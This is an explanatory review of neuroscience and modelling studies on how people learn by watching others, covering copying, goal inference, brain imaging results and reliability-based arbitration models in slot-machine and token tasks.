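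The fitted model handles these differences less directly than the example does. Its ε constants describe how beliefs change, but Collette and colleagues explain in their reply to reviewers that the constants can also capture each participant's tastes. This makes the model more flexible than its rivals, so a good fit to the middle machine doesn't prove that participants held the beliefs the model assigns to them.

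### How people chose

Participants learned from both demonstrators. Collette and colleagues compared how often participants and demonstrators chose each machine, with the machines ordered by the chooser's own tastes. The rank correlation was 0.7 for the similar demonstrator and 0.6 for the opposite one. Once the demonstrator's own learning had levelled off, participants picked their best machine about equally often in the two conditions. This rules out plain copying, which would have made that machine their least frequent choice after watching the opposite demonstrator.

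Overall, participants did somewhat worse with the opposite demonstrator (p = 0.04) on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. In comments published by *eLife*, the reviewers worried that the researchers had chosen the one-tailed test after finding that the two-tailed result wasn't significant. Collette and colleagues replied that they had expected learning from someone with different tastes to be harder.

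With the opposite demonstrator, participants chose their worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Collette and colleagues take this as a sign of something more sophisticated than copying, because someone who copies or inverts the demonstrator's choices should choose the worst machine more often and the best less often, with no change for the middle one. But there may be a simpler explanation, since a participant who remembered only which machine the opposite demonstrator avoided would pick the best machine reliably and mix up the other two.

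The comparison of models is stronger evidence. The inference model fitted better than copying with inversion in both conditions, and for almost every individual participant on a score that penalises extra parameters. It also fitted better than counterfactual copying and the ranking model, especially when the demonstrator had opposite tastes. As expected, the models differed most over the middle machine. Participants varied widely in how often they chose it after watching the opposite demonstrator, and the inference model predicted this variation much better than copying did.

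Collette and colleagues also checked that their method could tell the models apart. They generated artificial choices from each model, fitted all the models to those choices, and found that the method generally identified the model that had produced them. This shows that the models make different predictions, but it can't show that the right model was among those tested.

### Brain activity while watching and choosing

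An observer could value the machine in front of the demonstrator by how much the demonstrator would enjoy the food or by how much the observer would. These two values rise and fall together if the demonstrator has similar food preferences to the observer, but one rises as the other falls if their preferences are opposite. Brain activity that tracks the observer's own values should therefore correlate positively with the similar demonstrator's values and negatively with the opposite demonstrator's.

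Collette and colleagues found no region with that pattern. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex around the time of the demonstrator's decision correlated positively with his values in both conditions, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers conclude that observers simulate what it would be like to be the demonstrator.

Copying could produce a similar pattern of activity, since a demonstrator tends to pick the machines he values, and an observer who merely expected those picks would also show more activity for them. Collette and colleagues therefore compared the predictions of the copying and inference models at each point in the region. In the front part of the region, inference was the more likely explanation, with a probability above 95%.

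The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each observed choice shifted beliefs about the chosen machine. In the worked example, the first choice of A shifts beliefs by about 0.13 bits and the second by 0.08. The later choice of C, which the demonstrator had just rejected, shifts them by 0.14. When the screen revealed the demonstrator's choice, activity in several regions rose with this quantity:

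- the temporoparietal junction and neighbouring posterior superior temporal sulcus
- the pre-supplementary motor area
- the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum
- the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex

The responses were about as strong for the opposite demonstrator as for the similar one. Collette and colleagues caution that belief updates in their model occur together with changes in the machines' values. Some of these regions may therefore be responding to the changing values, particularly the striatum and the pre-supplementary motor area, which earlier studies had linked to learning the value of actions.

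The copying model's action prediction errors produced no result that survived the same statistical threshold. Burke and colleagues had found such errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in a task where participants could benefit from copying. Here the copying model described behaviour poorly, so there was little reason to expect its errors to match brain activity, and the missing signal doesn't show that copying was absent from the brain. Collette and colleagues did not directly compare belief updates with copying errors in the temporoparietal junction, so the evidence that its activity reflects inference in particular is weaker than for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

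When participants chose for themselves, activity in a different part of the medial prefrontal cortex, further forward, tracked how much the chosen machine was worth to them. This signal appeared only after they had watched the opposite demonstrator. It fits the idea that observers learn what each machine is worth to the demonstrator, then work out what it is worth to themselves when they have to choose.

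The main brain results are statistically sound because they pass a correction for searching the whole brain. The first version of the paper had searched within small spheres centred on locations from the laboratory's earlier studies. The reviewers objected that this choice could be arbitrary, and Collette and colleagues then dropped the spheres.

### The link with performance

Collette and colleagues ordered each participant's choices by the participant's own tastes, and those of the demonstrator with opposite tastes by his, then scored how closely the two matched. A score near 1 meant participants chose their own best machine about as often as he chose his, and a score of 0 meant they had just copied him. Participants with stronger value signals in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex scored higher (correlation of 0.39, p < 0.01). The correlation between scores and belief updates in the temporoparietal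 junction was 0.17, which was not significant.

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. With 43 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be weak or fairly strong. The sample is also too small to establish that the correlation differs between the two regions. The correlation does not show that the prefrontal activity causes good performance, since a participant who pays closer attention may both have a clearer signal and make better choices.

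Studying people with brain damage offers a partial test of whether the medial prefrontal cortex is needed for this kind of learning. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, participants learned whether someone else preferred smaller rewards sooner or larger rewards later. Those with medial prefrontal damage predicted these preferences correctly about 80% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. Healthy participants did slightly better (81% for impulsive people and 85% for patient ones), but people with damage elsewhere in the brain did about as well as the medial prefrontal group. The region therefore doesn't seem essential for learning what someone prefers, though people might still need it to work out what a slot machine dispenses.

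### Simulated players and known tastes

A simple learning program made the demonstrators' choices, but participants believed they were watching a live video feed of another player, and all of them said in interviews afterwards that they thought the demonstrators were real. The program used the same learning rate and the same evenly spaced values for everyone, so the two demonstrators differed only in their tastes. This made the two conditions easy to compare but the demonstrators more regular than most people.

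The computer also varied the delay before it revealed each choice, so participants could not use decision speed as a clue. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests hesitation. A model that records only which machine the demonstrator chose would leave out this information.

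Teaching participants the demonstrator's tastes beforehand removed another difficulty. Outside the laboratory, an observer may have to learn what someone likes and what the options offer at the same time. If a stranger keeps returning to one food stall, the food may be good or the stranger may have unusual tastes. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) found that people's own preferences affected how they learned someone else's, partly by shaping their initial expectations. In the slot-machine experiment, every participant had already passed a test on the demonstrator's preferences, so their own preferences were less likely to bias their learning.

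Collette and colleagues argue that inference should have another advantage over copying when new machines appear. Someone who knows roughly what each machine dispenses can compare a familiar machine with one they learned about elsewhere, even if no demonstrator ever chose between the two. The values a copier learns are meaningful only relative to the machines that were offered together. The experiment did not include trials with such new pairings, which would have tested the claim more directly than the fit to the middle machine does.

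### Why people may not always infer

Participants in the experiment had strong reasons to infer rather than copy. They had just spent a phase learning what the demonstrator liked, and in half of the sessions copying the demonstrator would have been foolish. The machines' probabilities never changed, so participants could use 100 observations to work them out.

The best evidence that inference is more general comes from the similar demonstrator. Copying him would have worked well, yet the inference model still described people's choices better. But each participant met both demonstrators and learned their tastes in advance, which may have encouraged participants to use the same approach for both. The flexible ε constants could also explain part of the better fit. A stricter test would use only similar demonstrators and not tell participants about their tastes.

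People can also learn from someone with different interests without inferring hidden rewards or copying exactly. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), groups of four searched grids of squares for rewards. Each person had their own grid, but the grids were correlated at about 0.6, so good squares for one player tended to lie near good squares for another. Players could see each other's choices and rewards, so unlike Collette and colleagues' participants, they did not need to infer the rewards. In the model that best predicted their behaviour, players treat another player's reward as a noisier version of their own and apply it to neighbouring squares as well. When the researchers lowered the correlation to about 0.1, a model that used no information from other players fitted best.

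In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, knowing the demonstrator's preferences added almost nothing, and a form of copying explained choices best. Comparing that result with this one suggests that the task strongly influences which strategy best explains people's choices.

Collette and colleagues also fitted each strategy only on its own, so someone who inferred on most trials and copied on the rest would have counted as an inferrer. Charpentier and colleagues later found that, in the token task, a model combining the two strategies predicted people's choices better than inference alone.

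## A task that separates copying from goal inference

Charpentier and colleagues showed participants what each machine was likely to dispense but hid what the demonstrator wanted, the reverse of Collette and colleagues' problem. They also varied which machines were available so that copying and goal inference would sometimes lead to different choices.

### The token task

Three slot machines dispense green, red and blue tokens. The colours on the front of each machine show its odds, so a machine that is three-quarters green dispenses a green token 75% of the time. At any moment one colour is worth 10 cents and the other two nothing, and the valuable colour changes without warning. On every trial one machine is greyed out, which leaves two to choose from.

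Participants first spent about five minutes playing a version in which the computer told them which token was valuable. In the main task, they had to work this out by watching a demonstrator. They were told that the demonstrator always knew the valuable colour and always chose correctly. Each of the eight blocks had 20 trials on which participants watched and 10 on which they played for money (160 and 80 in total).

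On an observed trial, participants saw the two available machines, then a video of the demonstrator pressing a button, then the token that came out. On their own trials, they had two seconds to choose, and again saw only the colour of the token. Because they never found out whether they had won, they could not learn which colour was valuable from their own results.

Vicarious reward learning was impossible too, because a blue token looks the same whether it is worth 10 cents or nothing. A participant might still have assumed, mistakenly, that the colour that came out most often was the valuable one. This strategy would work better than guessing, because a demonstrator who wants blue tokens gets more of them. However, it adds nothing for someone who is already inferring the goal, because once the observer knows which machine the demonstrator chose, the colour depends only on that machine's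 odds, which are on display. Charpentier and colleagues tested a model of this strategy, and it predicted only 58.7% of choices in their first group of participants and 58.5% in their second, compared with 50% for guessing.

Collette and colleagues' task and this one hide different things from the observer.

| | Collette and colleagues' food task | Token task |
|---|---|---|
| What the demonstrator wants | Known in advance | Hidden, and changes |
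| What each machine dispenses | Hidden, and stays the same | Displayed on the machine |
| What the demonstrator knows | Learns the odds by trial and error | Knows the odds and the valuable token |
| Whose interests the choices serve | The demonstrator's, which may be opposite to the observer's | The same token pays both |

In the token task, the demonstrator and the observer always want the same thing, so copying fails only when the goal has changed or the available machines are different.

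### The inference equations

The goal-inference model keeps a belief about each token, which is the probability that it is the valuable one. All three beliefs start at 1/3. Before each new observation, the model allows for the possibility that the goal has changed by moving a little of each belief to the other two tokens. For green, the calculation is

prior for green = 0.99 × old belief in green + 0.01 × (old belief in red + old belief in blue) / 2

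The model then multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the demonstrator's choice if that token were valuable:

new belief in green ∝ prior for green × likelihood of the choice if green is valuable

Because the demonstrator never errs, the likelihood is either 1 or 0. It is 1 if the chosen machine offers better odds of a green token than the other available machine, and 0 if it offers worse odds. The beliefs are then rescaled to add up to 1. The value of a machine is its odds weighted by these beliefs:

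value of machine = chance of green × belief in green + chance of red × belief in red + chance of blue × belief in blue

The softmax rule then turns these values into choices, as in the copying models.

The 1% leak is necessary because a belief of zero would stay at zero whatever it was multiplied by, so the model could never return to a token it had ruled out. The true goal changed more often than 1% of the time, but Charpentier and colleagues found in simulations that the smallest possible leak worked best at the rates of change they used. When the demonstrator is always right, a single choice that contradicts the old goal is enough to rule it out, so weakening the model's beliefs between such choices helps little.

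Participants might have expected more frequent changes than the model assumes. Charpentier and colleagues tested a second version that estimated the leak separately for each person. When used without copying, it predicted slightly more choices than the fixed version (68.3% against 67.8% in the first group, and 67.9% against 66.1% in the second).

### A worked example

Suppose the machines have these odds:

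| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On the first trial A is greyed out, and the demonstrator picks C over B. Someone who wanted red would have picked B, so the valuable token must be green or blue. On the second trial C is greyed out, and the demonstrator picks B over A. Someone who wanted green would have picked A, so the token must now be red or blue. Only blue fits both choices. The model still assigns red a small probability because the goal could have changed between trials.

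| Demonstrator's choice | Tokens that fit | Belief in green | Belief in red | Belief in blue | Shift in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Any | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| C over B | Green or blue | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.58 bits |
| B over A | Red or blue | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.99 bits |

The observer now has to choose between B and C. The demonstrator most recently chose B, but only because C, the best machine for blue tokens, was out of order. A one-step copier repeats that choice, while an observer who infers the goal takes C, which has a value of about 0.74, compared with 0.21 for B.

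The last column of the table gives the KL divergence. When the demonstrator never errs, this equals the observer's surprise at the choice, which is −log₂ of the probability the observer had given it. Before the second choice, the observer gave B a probability of about 0.5, so the surprise was about 1 bit. Brain activity that correlates with the belief update in this task could therefore reflect surprise at the demonstrator's choice, and the equations alone can't separate the two.

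A change of goal produces a far larger update. If the demonstrator next picks A over B, only green fits, so the belief in green jumps from 0.5% to 100%, a shift of about 7.6 bits. A mistake by the demonstrator would have the same effect, because the model cannot treat a choice as a slip. That is reasonable when the instructions promise a perfect demonstrator, but real people make errors, and an observer who expected them would revise their beliefs more cautiously. More broadly, Gonzalez and Chang warn that tightly controlled tasks can lead researchers to explanations too simple for real social interactions, in which people adapt to each other.

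### Why one machine is always unavailable

If the observer always had the same two machines as the demonstrator, copying the latest choice and inferring the goal would usually give the same answer. For example, after the demonstrator picks C over B, both strategies favour C if the observer has the same pair. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman note in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* that in their version of the task, where boats catch fish, goal inference can lead to a different choice from copying only when the observer's options differ from the demonstrator's.

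Gonzalez and Chang point out that the greyed-out machine also changes how much each choice reveals. In the example, picking C over B leaves two possible tokens, but picking C over A leaves only blue. A copier learns to favour C in both cases. For every pair of machines in the example, one choice identifies the token and the other leaves two possibilities.

The worked example separates goal inference from one-step copying, but not from learned copying. With a learning rate of 0.2, the two observed choices leave C with a score of 0.20 and B with 0.04. B's score is lower because the demonstrator passed it over on the first trial. A learned copier therefore also favors C, even though it knows nothing about blue tokens. To distinguish all three strategies, researchers need longer sequences or a model fitted to many choices.

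The token task can't easily separate copying a choice from copying a movement. Burke and colleagues had moved their pictures from side to side, but here each machine kept its position throughout a block, and participants watched the demonstrator press the button. Someone who repeated the choice would therefore also respond to the same position on the screen. The preprint calls the strategy "action imitation", while the published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), calls it "choice imitation".

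### Making each strategy harder

Charpentier and colleagues varied two features of the task, and the eight blocks covered all four combinations.

| | One change of goal per block | Five changes of goal per block |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 | Both strategies fairly easy | Copying harder |
| Odds of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | Goal inference harder | Both harder |

More frequent changes make the demonstrator's choices less consistent, which the researchers expected to hurt copying. Closer odds should make goal inference harder without affecting the demonstrator's choices, because the demonstrator always picks the better machine.

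In the model, the goal is just as easy to identify when the odds are closer, because the likelihoods depend only on which machine has better odds for each token, and that order stays the same. If the odds in the worked example become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the two observed choices still make blue 99% likely. But C is now worth about 0.50 and B about 0.30, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.54 to 0.20. With a softmax parameter β of 3, an observer picks C 64% of the time instead of 83%. Real participants may also find it harder to see which machine has more of a colour when the proportions are similar, but the model leaves this out.

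The expected effect of frequent goal changes depends on the type of copying. Levy and colleagues simulated learners at many rates of change and compared their winnings. Goal inference outperformed learned copying most when the goal changed on 10–20% of trials. When changes were very rare, the running score used in learned copying had time to settle on the right answer, and when they were very frequent, neither strategy was reliable. But the advantage of goal inference over one-step copying shrank steadily as changes became more frequent. Their one-step copier was cruder than the one in the token task, because it guessed whenever the demonstrator's last choice was unavailable. The result still weakens the argument that a changeable goal should push people toward inference, especially because one-step copying described people better than the running score did.

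### Evidence of both strategies

Thirty people took part in the first study and another 30 in the second, which repeated it. For each group, Charpentier and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict whether participants chose the left or right machine on their own trials. The regression combined two scores, both based on the demonstrator's choices since the goal last changed.

The *copying score* adds 1 each time the demonstrator chose the machine now on the left, subtracts 1 each time they passed it over, and adds nothing when it was unavailable. The *goal-inference score* uses what each observed choice implies about which token is valuable. For each choice, the researchers calculated how much more likely the left machine was than the right machine to dispense the valuable token, then added up the differences. In the worked example, the choice of C over B means the valuable token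 is green or blue. If both are equally likely, C has a 0.475 chance of producing the valuable token and B has a 0.125 chance, a difference of 0.35.

Both scores predicted people's choices in both groups (p < 0.0001 for all four results).

| Average coefficient (standard deviation) | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 0.87 (0.80) | 0.86 (0.60) |
| Goal-inference score | 1.17 (1.00) | 0.84 (0.85) |

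A coefficient of 0.87 means that each additional time the demonstrator had chosen the left machine multiplied the participant's odds of choosing it by about 2.4, with the goal-inference score held constant. The goal-inference coefficients are on a different scale because that score adds up differences in probability instead of counting choices, so the larger figure of 1.17 doesn't show that participants in the first group relied more on inference than on copying.

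A single strategy might have produced both effects, because the two scores often point to the same machine. Charpentier and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who used only one strategy and running the same regression on their choices. Over 1,000 repetitions, simulated goal-inferrers produced only the goal-inference effect, and simulated learned copiers produced only the copying effect. Either strategy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

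The scores are rough measures. Both reset whenever the goal changes, although participants weren't told about the changes and would have carried some old evidence forward. The goal-inference score treats each observation separately, so it doesn't combine "green or blue" and "red or blue" to conclude that the token is blue. The copying score gives the latest choice no more weight than earlier ones, so it can't show whether people copied only the latest choice or kept a running score.

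### From group averages to single choices

A group average can hide differences between people. If 15 people only copied and 15 only inferred goals, both average coefficients would be positive even though nobody used both strategies. Most of the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages, which shows that people differed considerably. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), a later online study of more than 1,000 people, used the same kind of task and sorted participants into four groups: those who mainly copied, those who mainly inferred goals, those who mixed the two, and those who did not seem to learn from the demonstrator.

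A participant with positive coefficients for both scores might combine the two strategies in every decision, or copy on some trials and infer on others. The coefficients may not distinguish these patterns, because both can produce the same average over 80 choices. The regression also assigns one fixed weight to each score, so it can't show whether a person's reliance on a strategy changes during the task.

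Levy and colleagues tried to identify strategies from particular choices. At the start of each of their eight blocks, 226 participants watched three choices by a demonstrator who always knew which fish was valuable:

1. The demonstrator chose a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over one with no chance.
2. The demonstrator chose a boat with an 80% chance over the one with no chance.
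3. The demonstrator chose the 20% boat over the one with no chance again.

Participants then chose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. Both kinds of copier should pick the 20% boat, because the demonstrator chose it most recently and most often. An observer who inferred the goal should pick the 80% boat. In simulations, these predictions held at every learning rate for copying and every plausible leak setting for goal inference.

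Participants picked the 80% boat, the one that fitted goal inference, 62% of the time on average, and the median participant did so 75% of the time. This is more direct evidence of inference than a regression coefficient, because neither form of copying favours that boat. But each person made only eight of these choices, and random guessing would pick the 80% boat half the time, so any one choice of it could reflect inference or luck. Choosing the other boat could reflect copying or a lapse of attention. Researchers can therefore only estimate the probability that a given choice came from each strategy, and the estimate depends on how their model combines the strategies.

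## How reliability sets the balance between the two

Charpentier and colleagues proposed a controller that combines copying with goal inference, giving more influence to whichever strategy currently seems more reliable. It estimates the reliability of each strategy, converts the estimates into an arbitration weight between 0 (only copying) and 1 (only goal inference), and uses that weight to mix the strategies' predictions. The researchers later simplified the controller so that it estimates the reliability of goal inference alone.

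### Rating goal inference

The goal-inference model gives each machine a value. If one machine is worth much more than the others, the model clearly favours it, and if the values are close together, the model offers little guidance. The controller measures this with the entropy of the values:

entropy = −Σ value × log₂(value)

The sum runs over the machines. In the blue-token example the three values add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as if they were probabilities. Entropy is highest, at 1.585 bits, when every machine is worth 1/3. A second formula turns low entropy into high reliability:

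emulation reliability = 1 − (entropy − lowest entropy) / (highest entropy − lowest entropy)

The lowest and highest entropies come from practice trials before the main task. Suppose they were 0.99 and 1.585 bits. The lower figure is the entropy for an observer who is certain of the goal when the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

In the example, the demonstrator picks C over B and then B over A, which leaves the observer 99% sure that blue is the valuable token. The table compares the steep odds in this example with the flat odds of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

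| | Steep odds | Flat odds |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in blue | 99% | 99% |
| Value of A | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Value of B | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Value of C | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1.01 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Emulation reliability | 0.97 | 0.16 |

The observer is equally sure of the goal in both columns, but the reliability is six times higher with steep odds.

### Rating copying

The original controller rates copying by how well it predicted the demonstrator's latest choice. It takes the action prediction error from the learned copying model and rescales it in the same way:

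copying reliability = 1 − (error − lowest error) / (highest error − lowest error)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the demonstrator's choice of C produces an error of 1. The choice of B then produces an error of 1.2, because B's score fell to −0.2 when the demonstrator passed it over. If errors in the practice trials covered the whole possible range from 0 to 2, copying reliability is now 0.40. The calculation doesn't use the machines' odds, so the result is the same whether they are steep or flat.

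### From reliability to a choice

A logistic function turns the difference between the two ratings into the arbitration weight, ω:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^−(emulation reliability − copying reliability + δ))

The number δ is a personal bias. A positive δ favours goal inference and a negative one favours copying, whatever the ratings. The weight then mixes the two strategies' predictions:

probability of choosing C = ω × (probability according to goal inference) + (1 − ω) × (probability according to copying)

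Suppose the observer has no bias, must choose between B and C, and has a softmax parameter β of 3 for both strategies. With steep odds, ω is 0.64. The probability of choosing C is 83% under goal inference and 62% under learned copying, so the mixture gives 76%. With flat odds, ω drops to 0.44. Goal inference then gives C 64% and learned copying still gives it 62%, so the mixture gives 63%.

A weight of 0.64 could describe someone who relies on goal inference for 64% of choices and copying for the rest, or someone who blends the two in every choice. Both would produce the same probabilities, so the model can't distinguish them.

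### Nine models, and then a tenth

Charpentier and colleagues fitted nine models to their first group of participants (Study 1), then preregistered them before collecting data from a second group of 30 participants (Study 2). Two of the models used the controller to combine copying and goal inference. Most of the others used only one of these strategies, including two that kept a running score for each token instead of using Bayesian updating. A token's score rises when the demonstrator's choice fits it and falls when it doesn't, so one contradictory choice can't rule a token out.

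The researchers scored the models in two ways. To measure prediction accuracy, they averaged the fitted parameters of 24 people, used the averages to predict the choices of the other six, and repeated this with many different groupings. The second score, the integrated Bayesian information criterion (iBIC), measures how well a model fits the whole group's choices while allowing each person to have their own parameters. It penalises models with more parameters, and a lower score is better.

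| Model | Accuracy, Study 1 | Accuracy, Study 2 | iBIC, Study 1 | iBIC, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, fixed leak | 67.8% | 66.1% | 2416 | 2458 |
| Goal inference, personal leak | 68.3% | 67.9% | 2384 | 2368 |
| Learned copying, fixed learning rate | 71.3% | 71.6% | 2448 | 2455 |
| Learned copying, changing learning rate | 70.5% | 69.8% | 2493 | 2472 |
| Running score for tokens, fixed learning rate | 67.1% | 67.4% | 2610 | 2537 |
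| Running score for tokens, changing learning rate | 65.4% | 64.8% | 2724 | 2597 |
| Arbitration, fixed leak | 76.5% | 74.9% | 2296 | 2321 |
| Arbitration, personal leak | 73.9% | 72.1% | 2367 | 2291 |
| Learning from the colours that come out | 58.7% | 58.5% | 3046 | 3052 |
| Revised arbitration (added later) | 76.5% | 76.2% | 2236 | 2241 |

Among the preregistered models, arbitration with a fixed leak was the most accurate in both studies and had the best iBIC in Study 1. In Study 2, the version with a personal leak had a better iBIC but was less accurate. Charpentier and colleagues kept the fixed leak because it was simpler and let them use one model throughout.

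Of each participant's 80 choices, arbitration correctly predicted about four more than the most accurate single strategy in Study 1, and between two and three more in Study 2. It is less clear which single strategy did better, because copying had higher accuracy but goal inference had the better iBIC.

These results support a combination of strategies over either one alone, but they don't show that the balance changes from trial to trial. Showing this would require the arbitration model to outperform a *fixed mixture*, in which each person gives goal inference a constant share of control. Charpentier and colleagues mention this possibility in their introduction, but none of the ten models in the preprint is a fixed mixture. In their simulations, artificial participants who followed the arbitration model reproduced both the copying effect and the goal-inference effect in people's choices,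 but a fixed mixture would presumably do so too, since it contains both strategies.

### Why the revised model ignores copying reliability

After Study 2, the brain signals that the researchers had expected for copying, including one for its reliability, had failed to replicate. Charpentier and colleagues responded by changing two parts of the model. They replaced the running score with one-step copying, and they removed copying reliability from the weight:

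ω = 1 / (1 + e^−(emulation reliability + δ))

An observer who follows this model infers the goal when doing so gives a clear answer and otherwise tends to copy, regardless of how well copying has worked.

The revision makes a large difference in the example because one-step copying favours B, the demonstrator's latest choice, and gives C a probability of only 5%. With no bias, ω is 0.73 for steep odds and 0.54 for flat odds. The observer therefore picks C 62% of the time with steep odds but 37% with flat odds.

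The revised model had a better iBIC than any preregistered model in both studies. Charpentier and colleagues also describe its accuracy as higher in both, although in Study 1 the top two scores are the same to one decimal place. In Study 2 its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher than the original controller's, or about one more correctly predicted choice per person. It has three parameters instead of four, which may explain part of its better iBIC but not the gain in accuracy.

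Both parts changed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. There is separate evidence for one-step copying. In Levy and colleagues' fishing version of the task, a mixture of goal inference and one-step copying fitted far better than a mixture of goal inference and learned copying (iBIC of 14,670 against 15,106). Goal inference alone scored 15,102, so adding learned copying did not improve the fit. These mixtures were fixed, though, so they provide no evidence for removing copying reliability from a controller, or for having a controller at all.

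The revised model was also exploratory. The description of the study's brain maps on NeuroVault, an online archive, labels the model as not preregistered. Charpentier and colleagues devised it after seeing the results of both studies, so Study 2, which had independently tested the original nine models, could not do the same for this one. In its favour, the idea came mainly from the brain data, and people's choices could have contradicted it. The researchers argue that a model that does well in two separate groups is probably sound, but they call for a new study to confirm it.

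The published abstract of *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* describes control as shifting "toward the most reliable strategy". That description fits the original controller, but the revised one never compares the two strategies' reliability.

### How the balance shifted between conditions

Charpentier and colleagues expected people to rely most on goal inference when the odds were steep and the goal changed often, and least when the odds were flat and the goal changed only once per block. They used the original controller to calculate each person's average weight on goal inference in these two conditions. It was 0.60 in the first and 0.47 in the second in Study 1, and 0.55 and 0.43 in Study 2. Across all four conditions, steep odds and frequent changes both raised the weight, and the odds had the stronger effect.

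These differences are highly significant (p < 0.0001 in both studies), but they are weak evidence that people changed strategy, because the model's equations largely guarantee them. Flat odds lower emulation reliability for every observer, and the model has no parameter that would let a participant ignore this. Someone who used the same mixture throughout would still receive a lower weight in the flat blocks. The results look much as one would expect if the formula produced the shift. In Study 1, the weights varied widely between people (standard deviation about 0.26), but the change in weight between conditions varied much less (standard deviation about 0.05, inferred from the test statistic).

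A second analysis does not use the controller. For each condition, the researchers compared the average probability that the best-fitting goal-inference model and the learned copying model assigned to the participants' actual choices. Positive numbers in the table mean that the goal-inference model predicted those choices better.

| Condition | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep odds, one change of goal | +0.051 | +0.050 |
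| Steep odds, five changes of goal | +0.059 | +0.061 |
| Flat odds, one change of goal | −0.053 | −0.045 |
| Flat odds, five changes of goal | +0.007 | +0.009 |

The pattern replicated closely. Goal inference did better whenever the odds were steep, and frequent changes in the goal made little difference. When the odds were flat, copying did better if the goal was stable, but neither strategy had a significant lead if the goal changed often.

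Unlike the weights, these numbers could have shown the opposite pattern, but they too can change when a person's strategy doesn't. For example, a participant might be sure that blue is valuable and choose C over B in both kinds of block. With the example's settings, goal inference gives that choice a probability of 83% with steep odds and 64% with flat odds, while learned copying gives it 62% in both cases. Goal inference's lead therefore shrinks from 21 percentage points to 2, even though the participant has inferred the same goal and made the same choice. Frequent changes of goal can have a similar effect on copying, because they make its running scores a worse guide to what any well-informed person will choose.

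The revised model also makes a different prediction about frequent goal changes. In the original controller, they raise the weight because the demonstrator's surprising choices make copying look unreliable. The revised model leaves out copying reliability, so a change of goal can affect the weight only through the observer's beliefs, and it often leaves the observer less sure of the goal for a while. If anything, frequent changes should then push people slightly toward copying. The weights that Charpentier and colleagues report for each condition come from the original controller, so they don't show whether people's behaviour fits this prediction.

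### What "reliability" measures

Emulation reliability does not measure how likely an observer's inference is to be right, which is what "reliability" would ordinarily mean. Flat odds reduce the benefit of knowing the goal, but they do not make it harder for a perfect observer to identify. If blue tokens are worth 10 cents, taking C instead of B earns an extra 5.5 cents on average with steep odds and only 2 cents with flat odds.

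Suppose one observer plays with flat odds and is certain that blue is valuable, while a second plays with steep odds, has seen only the choice of C over B, and can't tell whether green or blue is valuable. On the scale used in the example, reliability is 0.17 for the first observer and 0.29 for the second. The controller would therefore push the first observer more strongly toward copying, even though that observer knows the goal.

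A high rating doesn't guarantee a correct inference either. Suppose the observer with steep odds is 99% sure that blue is valuable, and the goal then changes to red. If the demonstrator next chooses B over A, that choice is consistent with either token being valuable. The observer remains about 98% sure of blue, and emulation reliability stays at about 0.96 even though the inference is now wrong. Copying reliability, by contrast, falls when the demonstrator does something surprising. The original controller thus compares how clearly the values favour one machine with how well copying predicted the demonstrator's latest choice, and relies on rescaling to make the two ratings comparable. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, a later study of how people combine watching with their own experience, the model uses prediction errors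 to rate both sources.

Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that emulation reliability is lowest when the answer is hardest to work out from the machines' colours. A participant may struggle to compare a machine that is half green with one that is 30% green, or may not bother. People may therefore copy more in flat blocks because they are uncertain about the goal, because using it gains them less, or because the comparison is difficult.

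The token task can already help separate these explanations, because some of the demonstrator's choices identify the valuable token and others leave two possibilities. The machines look and pay the same in both cases, so only the uncertainty about the goal differs. If people relied more on copying after ambiguous choices than after revealing ones, uncertainty about the goal would be the likely cause. Testing this would require analyzing the two kinds of choice separately, since averages over whole blocks can't show the difference.

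### How far reliability can move the weight

Even if emulation reliability were a perfect measure, it would have limited power in the revised model. The formula has no slope parameter to set how strongly a person responds to reliability. As reliability rises from 0 to 1, the weight can increase by at most about 0.24, and only for someone whose bias is −0.5. For someone with a bias of 2, who strongly favours goal inference, it rises from 0.88 to 0.95. The original controller allows a larger swing of up to 0.46, because its two ratings can move in opposite directions. (Ratings outside the range seen in practice could stretch these limits.)

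The model therefore can't represent a person who switches completely from one strategy to the other as reliability changes. It also can't represent someone who doesn't respond to reliability at all. Multiplying emulation reliability by a slope, *k*, would cover both cases:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k* × emulation reliability + δ))

When *k* is 0, the mixture is fixed, and when *k* is large, the observer switches sharply between the strategies. Fitting *k* to people's choices would directly measure how much reliability matters, though the task may provide too few choices to estimate it well for each person. Each participant made 20 choices per condition. Suppose the weight differs by 0.13 between two conditions, as it did in Study 1, and the strategies disagree strongly on every trial, with goal inference giving one machine a probability of 83% and one-step copying giving it 5%. The difference in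 weight would then change only about two of the 20 choices.

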